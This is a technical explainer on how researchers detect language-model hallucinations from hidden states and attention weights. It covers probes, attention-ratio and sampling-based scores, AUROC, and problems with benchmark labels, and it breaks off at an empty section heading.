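# Practical limits of detecting hallucinations from a language model's internal activations

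## Activations, hallucinations and detectors

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time, using numerical weights learned from very large amounts of writing. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is false or has no support in a document that the user supplied. Many detection methods examine the finished text. Others examine activations, the numbers that the model computes while producing each word. In these methods, a small program takes in some of the activations and returns a score for how likely the output is to be wrong. Such detectors often do well on the model and data they were fitted to, but their reliability on other models and data is much less certain.

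### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two earlier transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mid-sized open model in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), each list has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in that model. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the vector already there. For the token at position *i* and layer *ℓ*:

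$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *x* is the running vector, *a* is the sum of what the attention heads add and *m* is what the feed-forward block adds. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. The paper also notes that rotating the whole space of vectors, along with the matrices that use it, would not change the model's behavior. So the 500th number in a hidden state need not mean anything alone. Information lies in directions, which are combinations of many numbers and depend on the weights of the particular model.

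Attention heads carry information from one position to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" for each token it can draw on, compares them, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted blend of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and do much of the factual recall. For example, a block adds an "in San Francisco" direction to a vector that points strongly in a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction.

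Geva and colleagues describe a three-step process, which the Beats Music sentence illustrates. First, early feed-forward blocks add associations to the last token of the subject, "Music". (For the subject "Iron Man", converting the hidden state at that position into vocabulary gave high scores to "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".) Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last token of the sentence. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's position and add it at the sentence's last token. As evidence, the researchers report that blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the original answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%.

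After the top layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely token, and that token is "Apple", it adds "Apple" to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. Each run is called a forward pass.

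Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account covers only successful recall. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests one way recall can fail. Some attention heads respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject, which helps explain why wrong answers of the right kind appear among the top few candidates. For a prompt about Beats Music, those would be other companies. The effect may be weaker in larger models. Softmax also produces a full set of probabilities whether or not the weights hold the fact.

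Writing one token at a time can also cause errors. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give the example of a sentence that starts "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

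### What counts as a hallucination

In the plainest sense, a hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as "Beats Music is owned by Sony". A different standard compares the output with a source text, such as an article that the model has to summarise. *HAD* (2025) sets out the usual division under this standard between output that contradicts the source and output that the source cannot verify. The same sentence can be a hallucination under one standard but not the other. Azaria and Mitchell note that work on summarisation counts a detail missing from the article as a hallucination even when the detail is true. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is not a hallucination under the source standard, even though it repeats the article's false claims.

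Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, study a narrower category, invented entities, which are made-up names, dates or citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a detector can flag it as it appears, whereas a claim may take a whole sentence to complete. However, many errors assert a wrong relation between real things, and labels for invented entities can miss them. For example, a false claim that links Sony to Beats Music contains no invented name.

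All these categories describe the output. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the same model can answer correctly under other conditions. They repeat a question the model answered wrongly, paraphrasing it and varying the instructions and sampling settings without adding information. If any version produces the correct answer, they class the error as a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they class it as a "confabulation". Their definition of hallucination requires a confident error, so it excludes "I don't know".

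With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrongly answered questions in their trivia tests were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The split depends on the testing conditions. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, confabulations dropped to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Testing more paraphrases can also change a question's classification from confabulation to illusion, but never the reverse, so a confabulation is an error that no paraphrase tried so far has corrected.

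Lying means asserting what one believes to be false in order to mislead. A claim is false if it doesn't match the world and unsupported if it doesn't match a document, and an entity is invented if its name refers to nothing, regardless of belief or intent. The semantic illusion comes closest to a lie, because the same model can give the right answer. But Kim and colleagues compare it to the slip people make, without meaning to deceive, when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from clinical work on patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts, also without intent to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell use "lying" in their title, but their experiments test whether statements are true or false and do not measure intent.

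Researchers rarely agree on which of these they are detecting. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Two detectors may therefore score differently only because they had to predict different labels.

### Reading activations and the alternatives

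The most common trained detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit on hidden states from labeled examples. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. Other detectors need no training and compute a score directly, for instance from attention weights.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, sort detection methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only text, grey-box methods use the output probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internals. Anyone who can reach a model only through a chat window is therefore limited to black-box methods.

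Checking the text against outside evidence is the most direct test of whether it is true, but it is slow. Obeso and colleagues describe pipelines that split an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. Sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree in meaning takes fewer resources, but it still multiplies the computation needed for generation, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

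Output probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they depend on wording and length as well as truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that the model OPT-6.7b assigned the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer true sentence about water being essential for humans. Their probe scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

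Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, list these options in the order the model computes them: the outputs of single components, the hidden state, token probabilities, and the meanings of whole answers. Each stage is derived from the one before, so it can lose information but not add any. In one example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agreed on a wrong result, which looks like confidence, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. For an opinion question, the probabilities suggested uncertainty because they were spread over many phrasings of a single stance. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but it only establishes what information is available there. A classifier fitted on a few thousand examples may still fail to extract that information, or may pick up something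 else that correlates with the labels.

### How AUROC works

Most studies of detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

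AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector halved all six scores, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 would go from catching two hallucinations, with one false alarm, to catching none.

### Where the idea came from

In a paper first posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell argued that to predict the next token well, a language model needs some internal record of whether the sentence so far is true, and that a classifier should be able to find this record. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that this is a misconception from the past, while text that starts with "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

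"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested whether a small neural network could tell true sentences from false ones using the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b. The dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for LLAMA2, where guessing gives 50%. The same network on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, and asking OPT itself, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did no better.

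The harder test used 245 sentences written by OPT. Accuracy fell to 64% at best, although the AUROC was 0.76, because the detector ranked sentences better than its threshold separated them. When the researchers chose a new threshold using some of these sentences, accuracy on the rest reached 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and the researchers had no good explanation for the change.

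The method is appealing largely because it is efficient. The model already computes the hidden states to generate text, and Obeso and colleagues' probes score each token in the same forward pass with negligible extra computation. Probes might even provide a warning before any text appears. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on activations taken after the question and before the first token of the answer. In three model families, these probes were better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether the answer would be correct.

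Some of the signal available before generation can be found without reading the model's activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that hidden states predict whether the model's code will be correct, but prompt length alone also predicted success above chance, and the study corrected for it. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question text reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.53 on medical questions. Hidden states taken after the answer predicted correctness better than those taken before it, as expected, because only the later states can reflect what the model wrote.

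Reading activations partway through the model's reasoning is a compromise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from 48 tokens into the reasoning, keeping only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. A probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text. But across questions, the probe did not beat every method that used only the visible words.

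Three problems limit wider use of these detectors. A probe trained on one model's hidden states cannot be applied directly to another's, because architectures differ in the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the meaning of directions. Standard datasets record that an answer was wrong, but not which component or state inside the model caused the error. Detector scores also change when someone rewords the input, corrupts it or places it in a different context, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors performed close to chance outside their training data.

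## How detectors compute a score from hidden states and attention heads

Detectors differ in which activations they use and whether they need labeled examples. Probes need labeled examples, and so do the main attention-based methods, which measure how much the model draws on a source text. A few methods use no labels and measure how much several answers to the same question vary.

### Fitting a probe

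To build a probe, researchers run each labeled answer through the language model, save the hidden state at one layer and one token, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from it. Most choose the last token, because attention heads can bring information there from the whole answer. The usual classifier is logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h* and converts the total into a probability of hallucination:

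$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for answers labeled as hallucinated and close to 0 for the others. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 numbers in each hidden state, so the probe has about 4,000 weights, and the training set may contain only a few thousand answers. With so many weights, a probe can fit patterns that occur in the training set only by chance. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on hidden states from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The classifiers ranked the training examples perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) but reached only 0.83 to 0.92 on held-out examples from the same task. The standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights so that the fit uses them only where the data strongly support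 them.

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and trains for five passes through the data. It can separate the classes along a curved boundary, unlike logistic regression, but it needs about 1.1 million weights for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate network for each of five layers between the 16th and the 32nd. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilt the method, tried six layers and kept the best one for each model.

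Both kinds of probe assume that the chosen hidden state contains information about the label and that a simple function can extract it. They also assume that the relationship between activations and labels is the same in use as in the training data.

### A probe made from two averages

The simplest trained probe needs only the average hidden state of each class. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, and the training set contained six answers:

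| Label | Hidden states | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Hallucinated | (3, 0), (5, 2), (7, 4) | (5, 2) |

Subtracting the average hidden state of the sound answers from that of the hallucinated ones gives the mean difference, δ = (3, 0). To score an answer, the probe multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in δ and adds the results. The sound answers score 0, 6 and 12, and the hallucinated ones score 9, 15 and 21. The hallucinated answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 10.5, halfway between the two classes' average scores, would miss the hallucinated answer at 9 and wrongly flag the sound one at 12.

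This probe gives the second number no weight because its average is 2 in both classes. But subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for every sound answer and 3 for every hallucinated one, which separates the classes perfectly. This works because the second number tracks variation that both classes share, which the subtraction removes. Logistic regression can find a combination like this, but the mean difference alone cannot.

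Real hidden states behave in a similar way, at least under controlled conditions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. They used each dataset's own labels: false answers in TruthfulQA, and replies that depart from the supplied knowledge in the dialogue sets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The averages over all nine combinations were:

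| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
| Everything except the mean difference | 0.499 |

A single direction therefore gives a fairly good detector, but the other dimensions improve it considerably. To find out what they add, the researchers also fitted linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for variation shared by the two classes, much like the subtraction in the example. A version designed for high-dimensional data scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

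More complicated classifiers did not help in these tests. A network with 256 units came within 0.002 of regularised logistic regression in every combination, and SAPLMA averaged 0.919. Answer length explains little of the result, since word count alone gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

The drop to 0.499 is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the mean difference is necessary for detection. Removing the mean-difference direction gives the two classes the same average in the training data. Logistic regression then fits best when every weight is zero, so it gives every answer the same score, whatever else the hidden states contain. In the two-number example, removing δ leaves 0, 2 and 4 in both classes, and the AUROC falls to exactly 0.5 even though the second number was useful in combination with the first. The same drop would occur if the mean difference came from writing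 style and had nothing to do with hallucination.

Removing the direction also could not affect what the language model wrote, because the researchers deleted it from the classifier's input after the model had finished its computation. Testing whether the direction influences the output requires changing activations while the model generates text, which they did only in a small pilot with one model and one dataset.

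Lee and colleagues restrict their conclusions to paired examples, in which the model processes prepared answers, both sound and hallucinated, instead of writing its own. In another small pilot, they took 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them hallucinated. A probe trained and tested on paired examples reached 0.943 with this model. The mean difference from the paired examples scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing, and was almost perpendicular to the mean difference from those answers. The 0.952 therefore measures how well a probe can sort prepared text, but chatbot users need a detector for text that the model writes itself.

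The direction also varied between datasets. The mean differences of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that contained different categories of question. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and answer style, so a dataset artefact could produce the same pattern.

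### Predicting disagreement instead of error

Probes for factual errors need reference answers, or people to check each output. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training on a label that comes from the model's own behavior. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary. The method groups answers that mean the same thing, takes the share of answers *p* in each group *c*, and computes

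$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

For instance, if a model answers "Apple" seven times out of ten, "Sony" twice and "Dell" once, *H* is about 0.80 using natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, *H* is 0.

Researchers do this sampling only while preparing the training data. They label each question as high or low entropy and fit a linear probe to predict the label. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state, taken either from the second-to-last token of the answer or from the last token of the question, which is available before the model generates anything.

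Like sampling, probes trained on entropy miss false answers that the model repeats every time, because those answers have an entropy of 0 and are labeled low-risk in the training data. Probes trained directly on correctness performed better than entropy probes on the data they were fitted to.

### Combining layers and tokens

The best layer for a probe differs from model to model, and a probe on a single layer discards whatever the others contain. LayerMix, from Lee and colleagues' study, is a simple way to use several. It fits a regularised logistic regression on every layer and scores each one by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. It then keeps the five best layers, trains a probe on each, and averages their five probabilities:

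$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell \in \text{best five}} f_\ell\big(h^{\ell}(x)\big)$$

LayerMix reached an average AUROC of 0.954 on the paired examples. The best single layer, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, reached 0.952, and a probe on the middle layer reached 0.941 without any search. The main benefit of LayerMix is that it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance. Scoring the layers and training the probes takes about 35 seconds on 5,000 examples.

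LayerMix gives its chosen layers equal weight for every answer, whereas CLAP, introduced in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025), lets the weights depend on the answer. CLAP takes the hidden states from all layers at the answer's final token and treats them as a sequence, as if each layer were a word in a sentence. It compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers and adds a learned vector at the start. A transformer with one or two layers then moves information from the sequence into that vector, which a linear classifier converts into a score. The design assumes that hallucinations leave a pattern across layers and that the most useful layers differ between tasks.

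Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on two sets of factual questions and one of reasoning questions, and labeled answers by comparing them with reference answers. Across five models, CLAP's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer when both were trained and tested only on the model's default answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CLAP reached 0.681, while a score based on output probabilities reached 0.697. CLAP did better when its training data also included several sampled answers to each question, some right and some wrong. It then matched or beat the last-layer probes at classifying sampled answers for all five models. Lee and colleagues measured 0.928 for CLAP on their paired examples, below the middle-layer probe, but they note that its designers meant it for answers the model generates itself.

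ACT-ViT, from Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, uses every layer and every token of the answer. The hidden states form a grid with layers along one side and tokens along the other, and each cell contains a vector. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the grid as an image in which each cell is a pixel and the hidden-state numbers take the place of its colours. For a model with 50 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the grid for a 512-token answer takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, so the method has to shrink it first:

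1. Pooling divides the grid into regions and keeps the largest value of each number in each region, which gives a grid of fixed size whatever the model.
2. A linear adapter, a matrix specific to each language model, converts the hidden states to a common length.
3. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, cuts the grid into patches and computes a score from them.

The adapter lets one detector learn from several language models at once, because only the matrix in the second step differs between them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues assume that a linear transformation can approximately align different models' hidden states. That would hold if the models differed only by a rotation of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe, since a rotation is linear. For models with different training data and architectures, the assumption needs testing.

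### How far the model draws on a source text

Chuang and colleagues studied "contextual hallucinations", where the prompt contains the correct facts but the model writes something the prompt does not support. They suspected that such errors happen when attention heads give too little weight to the source text and too much to what the model has already written. Their detector, Lookback Lens, uses only attention weights. For each head *h* in layer *ℓ*, it computes the average weight on the *N* tokens of the prompt and on the *t* − 1 tokens generated so far, and then the lookback ratio:

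$$LR_t^{\ell,h} = \frac{A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{context})}{A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{context}) + A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{new})}$$

The ratio depends on length because it uses the average attention weight per token. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on a 100-token prompt and 20% on the answer so far. After ten generated tokens, the averages are 0.008 for the prompt and 0.02 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.29. After 100 generated tokens, the same 80:20 split gives averages of 0.008 and 0.002, so the ratio is 0.80. The first generated token has no earlier output to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), which uses the same measure, sets the average for new tokens to zero, which makes the ratio 1.

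Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages them over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each head. Chuang and colleagues trained the regression on summaries of news articles and on answers to questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgments matched human judgments for 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

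The results depended on how Chuang and colleagues divided the text. With passages already marked as sound or hallucinated, Lookback Lens, which uses attention ratios and was trained on question answering, reached an AUROC of 0.912 on held-out questions and 0.853 on summaries. A probe on the 28th layer's hidden states did about equally well, at 0.914 and 0.836. In use, nobody marks the passages beforehand, so the researchers also tested windows of eight tokens. Lookback Lens then scored 0.871 on question answering and 0.661 on summaries, while the probe scored 0.973 and 0.577. With these windows, attention ratios transferred better between tasks but did worse on the original one.

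The learned weights only partly support the idea behind the method. For some heads, more attention to the prompt predicted text without hallucinations, but for others, more attention to the model's own output did. Detectors that used only one kind of head performed worse than detectors that used the same number of heads chosen from both. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind help keep the answer internally consistent. A low lookback ratio in a single head is therefore not always a warning sign, and the detector needs labeled examples to learn which heads matter and whether a high or low ratio in each one predicts a hallucination.

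ReDeEP (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) combines attention with a measure of what the feed-forward blocks do. The researchers designed it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They count an answer as hallucinated if it contradicts or goes beyond accurate, relevant documents. In their account, this happens when the model relies too little on the documents and too much on what its weights store.

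The external context score measures the use of the documents. For each generated token and each attention head, the method takes the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight. It averages their hidden states from the last layer into a vector *e* and computes the cosine similarity with the last-layer hidden state of the current token, *x*:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

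ReDeEP uses this score only for "copying heads", which tend to make a token more likely in the output when they attend to it. Researchers can find these heads from the model's weights alone, by multiplying the matrices that connect a token at the head's input to the vocabulary scores at the output. If the resulting matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues, attending to a token tends to raise that token's score. The full calculation takes a lot of computing power for large models, so Sun and colleagues use an approximation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on sound answers than on hallucinated ones, so the difference was not confined to copying heads.

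The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. The method takes the running vector at the current token just before and just after the block, and converts each into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that point. It then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, *q* and *r*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

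$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{m_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v r_v \log\frac{r_v}{m_v}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + r)$$

If a block changes the probabilities from 80% "Apple" and 20% "Sony" to 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.13. A block that made the opposite change would get the same score, because the formula treats *q* and *r* alike. The score therefore depends on the size of the change, not on whether the prediction improved. A feed-forward block can also change the prediction by processing information that attention heads have brought from the documents, so a large change does not necessarily come from stored facts. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies that may not be exact.

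The final score for a token adds the parametric knowledge scores of selected layers, *F*, and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads, *A*:

$$S = \alpha\sum_{\ell \in F} P^{\ell} - \beta\sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} E^{\ell,h}$$

Averaging *S* over the tokens gives a score for the whole answer. Another version works on longer chunks of text. It replaces the similarity between hidden states with a similarity that a separate text-embedding model computes, so it relies partly on comparing the texts themselves.

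The formula has few parts, but labeled data determine most of its settings. For the token version on the RAGTruth benchmark, Sun and colleagues used one head and ten layers for Llama-2-7B (AUROC 0.73), two heads and 17 layers for Llama-2-13B (0.82), and three heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B (0.75). They also used a different β for each model. On Llama-2-7B, the context score alone reached 0.72, so the feed-forward part added little, and Dubanowska and colleagues nearly matched the combined score with a rule that used only the type of task.

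### Scores that need no labels

EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, needs no labeled answers. Like semantic entropy, it assumes that a model gives varied answers when it does not know the right one, but it measures the variation in hidden states instead of sorting answers by meaning. The model generates *K* = 10 answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words. The method takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer from the middle layer, and computes a table Σ of the covariances between the ten vectors. The score is

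$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of the table after adding a small constant, α = 0.001, to its diagonal. The constant prevents the logarithm of zero.

For example, with two answers whose vectors are each scaled to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the vectors. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the score is about −3.1. The score rises to −0.14 at a correlation of 0.5 and is close to 0 for uncorrelated vectors. A higher score means more varied answers, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination.

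Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its meaning was close enough to a reference answer, as measured by a separate language model. On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.827 on four question-answering datasets. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.836. It did slightly better than EigenScore on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. On the conversational dataset CoQA, raising the similarity required for a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.9 increased EigenScore's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.804.

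Like other sampling methods, EigenScore is weak at detecting errors that the model repeats consistently. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme activations near the top of the model while it generates the answers. For each number in the hidden state, they keep a record of recent values and cap anything in the highest or lowest 0.2%. This is meant to make the model less overconfident, so that its answers vary more when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 0.018, but that figure is averaged over all answers, so it does not show how many repeated errors clipping exposes. Detection also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and performance fell sharply when it was above 1.

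Implementations of EigenScore differ in ways that can affect its results. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares many detectors, averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and uses the last layer by default. Chen and colleagues had tested that combination and found it worse than using the last token of a middle layer. A low EigenScore result on such a benchmark may therefore be due to the choice of layer and token as much as to the idea behind the method.

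LLM-Check does not use sampling. As *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it applies a similar formula to the hidden states of the tokens within a single answer. This takes much less compute, but it assumes instead that the spread of hidden states across the tokens of one answer differs between sound and hallucinated text. On Lee and colleagues' paired examples, LLM-Check had an AUROC of 0.500 on all three datasets. This uniform result could mean that the assumption fails for prepared answers, or that the method was adapted to them incorrectly.

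## What a high score shows

A detector can do well on a benchmark without detecting hallucinations, because its AUROC measures only how well its scores predict the labels in the test set. Some of those labels are wrong, and even accurate labels may be predictable from something other than hallucination, such as the type of task or the length of the answer.

### How answers get their labels

The simplest way to grade answers is string matching, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the question is who owns Beats Music and the reference answer is "Apple", the wrong answer "Sony, which bought it from Apple" passes, while the correct answer "the company that makes the iPhone" fails. Text-overlap measures such as ROUGE count shared words, so a long correct answer can score badly against a one-word reference.

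Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a dataset of answers to questions about supplied documents. To collect hallucinations, they picked questions on which a large commercial model's answer had very little word overlap with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1). Human annotators found unsupported or contradicted claims in only 35% of the answers in the dataset. Very low overlap is therefore a poor sign of hallucination. The 35% is not an exact measure of how often overlap labels are right, because the dataset also includes two other models' answers to the same questions, and the annotators compared answers with the documents, not with the reference answers.

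Many studies use another language model to judge each answer. On TRIVIA+, a commercial model's verdicts matched the final human labels 74.9% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would have matched about 65%. In *RAGBench* (2024), a GPT annotator agreed with people on 93% of the test examples in DelucionQA, a set of questions about a car manual. But hallucinations make up only 1% to 20% of the examples in RAGBench's component datasets, so a judge that never flagged anything can reach 80% or more.

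Human annotators also make many mistakes when the documents are long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators on TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, barely better than the model. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so each sentence's label combines up to six votes.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had two people label each of nearly 18,000 responses. The two agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on which words were hallucinated in 78.8%. Both people can overlook the same error, so agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The labels also count anything the source does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Examples include a true statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source does not mention it, and a "no" where the source data has an empty field. A perfect detector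 of false statements would therefore be marked wrong on many of these responses.

Label errors limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a fraction *a* of the answers labeled as hallucinated are actually sound, and a fraction *b* of those labeled as sound are actually hallucinated. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to have

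$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The published accuracy, precision and recall of the TRIVIA+ judge imply that *a* is about 0.40 and *b* is about 0.12. A perfect detector would score only about 0.74 when measured against the judge's labels.

A detector that shares the judge's mistakes can score much higher against the judge's labels than against human labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this with a second judge, which used the first judge's prompt plus three examples of past mistakes. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged). The second judge's F1 was 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against the first judge's. The F1 of a fine-tuned detector, which worked differently, rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. Very high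 scores on a model judge's labels may therefore mean that the detector has learned to imitate the judge.

Some researchers avoid labeling by producing the errors on purpose. HaluEval prompted ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o slightly edit correct answers so that they conflicted with the source. Experts who checked 200 examples agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

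These labels are fairly clean, but the errors differ from natural ones. In the TRIVIA+ study, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.671 on question answering in RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Some of this gap may arise because F1 tends to be higher when more of the answers are hallucinated, and HaluEval has the highest share, at 50%. This cannot explain the whole gap, because a judge with no training on these datasets dropped much less, from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned detector had probably learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when asked to be wrong.

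### Targets that coincide in the training data

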